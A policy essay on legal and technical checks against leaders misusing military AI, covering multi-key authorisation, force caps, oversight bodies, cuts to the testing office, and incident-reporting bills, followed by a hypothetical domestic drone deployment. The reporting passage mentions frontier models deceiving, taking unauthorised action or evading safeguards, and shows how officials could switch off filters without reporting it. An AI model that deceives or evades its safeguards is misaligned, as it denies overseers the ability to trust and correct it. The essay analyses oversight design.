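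The harder problem is deciding who can change the geofence's map. If the unit can load a new map before each flight, the geofence prevents accidents but doesn't stop the unit from carrying out unlawful orders. If only the manufacturer can change it, the company gets the kind of control over operations that NSPM-11 forbids. If the Secretary of Defense holds the digital key, the geofence will stop a rogue colonel but not the Secretary or a president who tells the Secretary to unlock it.

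A stronger design would need two keys, one of them held outside the executive branch. A congressional committee probably could not hold the second key, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress cannot control executive decisions without passing a law. A judge could perhaps approve an exception, much as the FISA court approves wiretaps. Congress could also reserve the decision for itself, as Gillibrand's bill would for most autonomous weapons that its exceptions don't cover. Under the bill, both chambers would have to approve each system and mission in a joint resolution, and the approval would expire after three years. A president might still argue that any such lock interferes with his powers as commander-in-chief, particularly during an attack on the country.

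A cap on the force one person may command spreads control among several officers, so it does not depend on a second person's approval in the same way. If an officer may control no more than 50 armed drones, a force of 1,000 needs 20 officers, any of whom might refuse. With a cap of 500, it needs only two. The cap would have to be set by statute so that the department could not raise it alone. It would also do little good if a president could choose the officers for their loyalty.

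Similar limits could apply to surveillance. An agency could store people's movements under random labels while a court kept the list that matches labels to names. This would offer limited protection, because a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to identify without the list. Deleting the location data after a few weeks would protect people better, because a later president could not search deleted records. He could still buy the data again from a broker unless Congress had made that illegal.

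## Giving oversight to bodies outside the chain of command

A court or a committee of Congress can hold a president to the law only if it learns of an order in time, has the power to stop it, and isn't stripped of that power for using it. No US body fully meets all three conditions. Some can stop an operation but depend on the executive to tell them about it, and others can read almost everything but can only report what they find.

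| Body | What it can stop | Access to secrets | Who can dismiss its head | How an executive could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Spending, and anything it prohibits by law | Officials decide what to send | Voters; party colleagues can replace a committee chair | Late or partial notice; a veto |
| Federal courts | Actions that a person with standing challenges | Judges may read secret evidence, but the government may resist | Congress, by impeachment | Secrecy, so that nobody knows enough to sue |
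| Defense Department inspector general | Nothing directly | Nearly everything, unless the Secretary prohibits an inquiry | The President, with 30 days' notice to Congress | The Secretary's prohibition, or a long vacancy |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress | Nothing directly | Most records, but weaker rights to intelligence files | Congress, by impeachment or joint resolution | Slow or incomplete answers |
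| The Pentagon's operational testing office | Full production of major weapons until it has reported on their tests | Test data and related records | The President, who must give Congress reasons | Fast-track purchases; staff cuts |

Congress can end an operation by law, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president with the support of just over a third of either chamber can usually continue it. The Secretary of Defense may restrict reports on the most sensitive programmes to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. Those members can't easily ask an outside engineer what an AI model does.

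Judges can act within days, but the government can claim that evidence is too secret for a court. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash, and no judge read the report first. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the secret equipment on board. A log of officials' instructions to an AI agent is the kind of evidence a government would try to withhold in the same way.

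The inspector general has better access than a court, but the Secretary can prohibit an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed that a president has a simpler way to avoid the office's oversight, which is to dismiss the inspector general.

The head of GAO is much safer from dismissal, but he probably couldn't hold a second key to authorise the use of an autonomous weapon. The Supreme Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO could still audit the weapon. An official inside the executive branch could hold the key, but the President could usually dismiss him. Judges are the most realistic choice, especially those of the FISA court, because the Chief Justice, not the President,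 picks them.

### The cuts to the testing office

Protecting the head of an oversight office isn't enough if someone else can remove the staff. The Pentagon's operational testing office must determine whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order cut the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. According to the memo, the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

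The Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a steeper fall in authorised civilian posts at DOT&E, from 126 to 30, and a budget cut of almost 80%. The two sets of figures are compatible because only 82 of the 126 posts were filled. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), a fact sheet from a watchdog group, adds that Hegseth ended DOT&E's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

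The office then planned to oversee 152 programmes, down from 251 the year before, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. It dropped from its list the Army's new rifle, the first successor to a series of rifles whose malfunctions had helped lead to the office's creation. Even with the shorter list, each member of staff had about 3.3 programmes to oversee, up from 2.7.

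GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

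The Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route for new technology is a bigger gap for AI. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on this route. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active ones, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, so a leader could avoid an awkward test report by buying a weapon that way.

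Congress had told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected testing. The office had not done so as of May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should add the fast track to the office's mandate, give its deputy directors higher rank, and let the office keep its own store of test data.

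The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the 2027 defence bill on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). One section of the text (U.S. House of Representatives) covers the office's deputy directors, and another covers a repository of test data at a different body, the Test Resource Management Center. A minimum staff level set in law would protect the office better than either provision, because a secretary could not then cut its staff below that level by memo.

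### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The 2026 defence act also required the Secretary to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members are the deputy chiefs of the services, under secretaries, the department's chief AI officer and anyone else from the department or its innovation centres whom the Secretary considers appropriate. It has no seat for a judge, a legislator's nominee or an inspector general.

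The committee must forecast how AI will develop, study what adversaries may do with it and propose a strategy for adopting it. The strategy must include guardrails that prevent misuse and keep human decision-making "to the extent practical", as well as an assessment of whether people can override the AI. The committee cannot block a purchase or an operation. It may be useful for planning, but it provides very little check on the leadership, because the leadership runs it.

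Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans. As of 30 June, no public material showed that the Secretary had established it, though nothing required him to announce it.

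Most usefully, the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. Legislators should check what the report means by "misuse". If the term covers hackers and careless operators but not an unlawful order from the Secretary or the President, they can ask about such orders before the committee ends on 31 December 2027.

Oversight bodies may also have to get used to new vocabulary. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The statute has its own definition of AI, so renaming an office or a product does not remove the duties that come with it.

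### Reports on frontier models

Congress can't oversee a model's failures if only the company that built it knows about them. Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would have to report serious incidents. They would have 72 hours to report theft of a model or tampering with it, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress could therefore learn of a theft as long as ten days after the company did, and of deceptive behaviour as long as two weeks after.

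*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a narrower bill that Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose their security practices, who can access the model's weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate. The deadlines for reporting incidents are the same, but these reports would go to the Pentagon.

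The bills are a sensible response to spies, saboteurs and unreliable models, but they would do far less about a leader who misuses a working model. Gillibrand's list of reportable incidents includes "unauthorized alteration" of a model's instructions, safety filters or monitoring. If the Secretary ordered a unit to switch off a filter, his lawyers would say the change was authorised, and nobody would have to report it. Adding to the list any change that removes a refusal or a log, whoever approved it, would close most of this gap.

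The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill has a related weakness. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that the proposals focus on technical failures, and that few require anyone to record civilian harm or cases where people relied too heavily on the software.

### Dividing control of the force

To guard against AI that is loyal to one leader or available only to him, Forethought proposes buying military AI from several providers, capping the force one person may direct, and having several people authorise its use.

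Cryptography can enforce a requirement that several authorities approve an order. Each authority holds a digital key, and the weapon or agent stays locked until enough of them have signed. Suppose two key holders are each reachable within an hour 90% of the time. If both must sign, an urgent lawful order can go ahead within the hour 81% of the time. Adding a third holder and requiring any two signatures raises that to about 97%. But if each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unlawful order, the change also raises the risk that such an order gets through from 1% to 2.8%. The gain in availability seems worth the added risk, but only while the holders judge independently. If the President appoints all three, the lock may add little protection beyond requiring his own signature.

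A cap on the automated force one person may direct should depend on location, because a drone force too small to matter much in the Pacific could be enough to control a capital city. The cap should also count any general-purpose agent the person uses to direct other systems, along with those systems. Otherwise an officer limited to 50 drones could comply while his agent directed 1,000.

Buying AI models from several suppliers can make control better or worse, depending on how the military uses them. Suppose two models each accept a particular unlawful order 10% of the time, independently. A commander who may use either has a 19% chance of finding one that accepts. If both must accept, the order has a 1% chance of going ahead. But requiring both would also block about 2% of lawful orders if each model, again independently, wrongly refuses 1% of them. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI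 companies give it alternatives if one fails or withdraws, but they add a check on unlawful orders only if someone requires more than one model to accept an order.

### Access for the other branches and protection for staff

Access to logs helps a committee only if it can review them. If a headquarters' AI agents produced 100,000 log entries a day, reviewing them at one entry a minute would take more than 200 full-time staff. Congress would need software to pick out the suspicious entries, and it should not borrow that software from the agency under review.

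Forethought wants Congress and the courts to use more AI and hire more technical experts. It would require agencies to log their use of AI, make the logs federal records and send automatic warnings of suspicious behaviour to a body such as the FISA court. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. An executive order gives parts of the executive branch access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. For equal access, cleared staff in Congress and the courts would need to get the same models on the same day as the executive, on computers it could not monitor or switch off.

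People who see misuse also need a way to report it that the leadership cannot block. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the Ukrainian president. The intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. By law it should then have gone to Congress within a week, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, held it back after consulting the Justice Department. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told the intelligence committees about it, and Trump dismissed him the following April. A better rule would let an employee with a security clearance take a complaint straight to a congressional committee and send a copy to the inspector general. The rule should also cover the AI supplier's engineers, because they may be the first to notice that someone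 has changed a model's instructions.

All of these measures have costs:

| Proposal | Speed | Secrecy | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several authorities | Minutes to days for each order | Every key holder learns of the operation | Low, mostly secure links and people on call |
| Cap on the force one person directs | Slower to mass forces in a large battle | Little change | High, because it needs more trained officers |
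| Several suppliers | Slower fielding, since every model needs tests | More companies hold secrets | High, because much of the work happens twice |
| Equal access for Congress and courts | Little effect on operations | More copies of a model for spies to steal | High, for secure computers and cleared experts |
| Protected reporting | An inquiry may delay a programme | More people may hear about it | Low |

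Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if a foreign rival defeats it. This concern strongly supports exempting missile defence from outside approval, but only weakly supports exempting operations inside the country, where officials usually have hours or days to decide.

### Germany, Britain and China

Germany gives its parliament the most formal control of the three. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that armed deployments abroad need the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house, and a 2005 statute sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the duration, the cost and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can later recall the troops. In an emergency the government may act first, but must then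 ask for approval without delay.

German law also lets soldiers refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and it forbids them to obey one that would involve committing a crime. Soldiers may also write directly to a parliamentary commissioner whom the Bundestag elects and the defence minister can't dismiss.

These rules are better than the American ones for dealing with a leader who breaks the law, but a chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder tied the deployment for the war in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence and won with two votes to spare. The statute also defines a deployment by the involvement of soldiers. A mandate for 200 soldiers could cover 200 infantry, or 200 drone controllers with 50 weapons each. The government must also describe the forces' capabilities, so legislators can spot the difference, but the number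 of soldiers they approve no longer limits the force by itself.

Britain relies much more on ministers and custom. The prime minister can send forces to war under the royal prerogative, without a vote in Parliament. David Cameron gave up plans to strike Syria in 2013 after losing a vote, but Theresa May joined strikes there in 2018 without holding one first. The Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI are in JSP 936, a policy published in November 2024 that requires defence organisations to assess the risks of their AI and appoint senior officers responsible for its use. The ministry can rewrite JSP 936, so the policy has the same weakness as Directive 3000.09.

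In Britain, the House of Commons can remove a government by a simple majority, and a governing party can replace a prime minister even sooner, whereas a US president has a fixed term. Britain also requires a second authority to approve some ministerial decisions. When a minister signs a warrant to intercept communications, a judicial commissioner must normally approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the commissioner reviews it within days. A similar rule could govern the domestic use of military AI.

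China's army answers to the Communist Party, not the state. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and political officers and Party committees sit alongside commanders throughout the forces. No independent court or legislature can stop an order, so officers' loyalty matters a great deal to Xi, and he has repeatedly doubted it. The Party expelled two former defence ministers in 2024 and a vice-chairman of the commission in 2025. In January 2026 the authorities put the commission's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation, and the military's newspaper accused him of undermining the chairman's authority.

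Chinese military writers also doubt officers' competence. For about a decade they have used the slogan "five incapables" for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Some writers hope AI will make up for these weaknesses. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in a 2024 review of dozens of Chinese journal articles that experts worried about unreliable systems, poor data and vulnerable networks. A common formula is that people lead and machines assist.

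Xi would have a motive to replace untrustworthy generals with software, but no public evidence shows that the purges have led to more automation. With software, he would still have to trust the engineers who built it and whoever fed it information, and political officers have much less experience watching them.

### A deployment in five days

Suppose a US state legislature is about to certify an election result that the President disputes. He invokes the Insurrection Act and orders the Pentagon to secure the state capital within five days with 400 armed drones. An AI model will search camera footage for "armed insurgents", and the drones may attack the people it picks out without an operator deciding anything further. The Justice Department has written an opinion that the plan is lawful. Suppose too that Congress has enacted Gillibrand's bill.

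The first check that could stop the deployment is a vote in Congress. The bill bans autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, and weapons that choose their own targets are exempt only if those targets are equipment or missiles. Drones that select people would need a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The ban holds if Congress does nothing, so stopping the drones does not require a majority against the President. A committee could also hold the resolution for 20 days, far longer than the President has. The Coons-Reed bill has the opposite default for some weapons. According to Just Security, it would exempt systems that the Secretary considers "safer and more reliable" and that humans supervise continuously, if Congress is notified and does not object. A Congress too divided to object would let those systems through.

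A determined Pentagon would try to get its drones exempted as semi-autonomous weapons. Its lawyers could claim the exemption if an operator had selected a target group such as "armed persons near the capitol". Gillibrand's bill denies the exemption to any weapon that also has an autonomous mode, but engineers could remove that mode. The security scholar Michael Klare, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, considers the exceptions in two of the Senate bills strict, but concedes that a determined department "will always find a way to get around Congress".

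Once the label has changed, the remaining checks in the bill are weaker. An under secretary or the Vice Chairman must approve the system in writing, but the President can replace anyone who refuses. The Secretary must certify the drones to Congress 30 days before fielding them, though he may have done so years earlier for use abroad. He must also give notice 15 days before the first deployment of a category of high-risk AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. If the category is already in use, he does not have to give notice again.

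A judge with a second key would then be the first person able to stop the drones before they flew. Without that key, a cap of 50 drones per officer would require eight officers to take part. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, all eight would still comply about 66% of the time. The testing office could warn that nobody had tested the drones in a crowded city, but it couldn't forbid their use. The inspector general and GAO probably wouldn't get involved until after the vote.

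Under the law as of early December 2026, a federal court would be the first outside body with a real chance to intervene. Unlike someone whom an agency has profiled in secret, the state would know about the deployment and could sue at once. Oregon sued over a National Guard deployment on 28 September 2025 and won a temporary order six days later. Here that would be a day too late, although a judge can act within hours if the danger is obvious. The state's lawyers should first ask for the document that classifies the drones as semi-autonomous. Congress could make their case much easier by specifying that choosing a category of people does not count as choosing a target.
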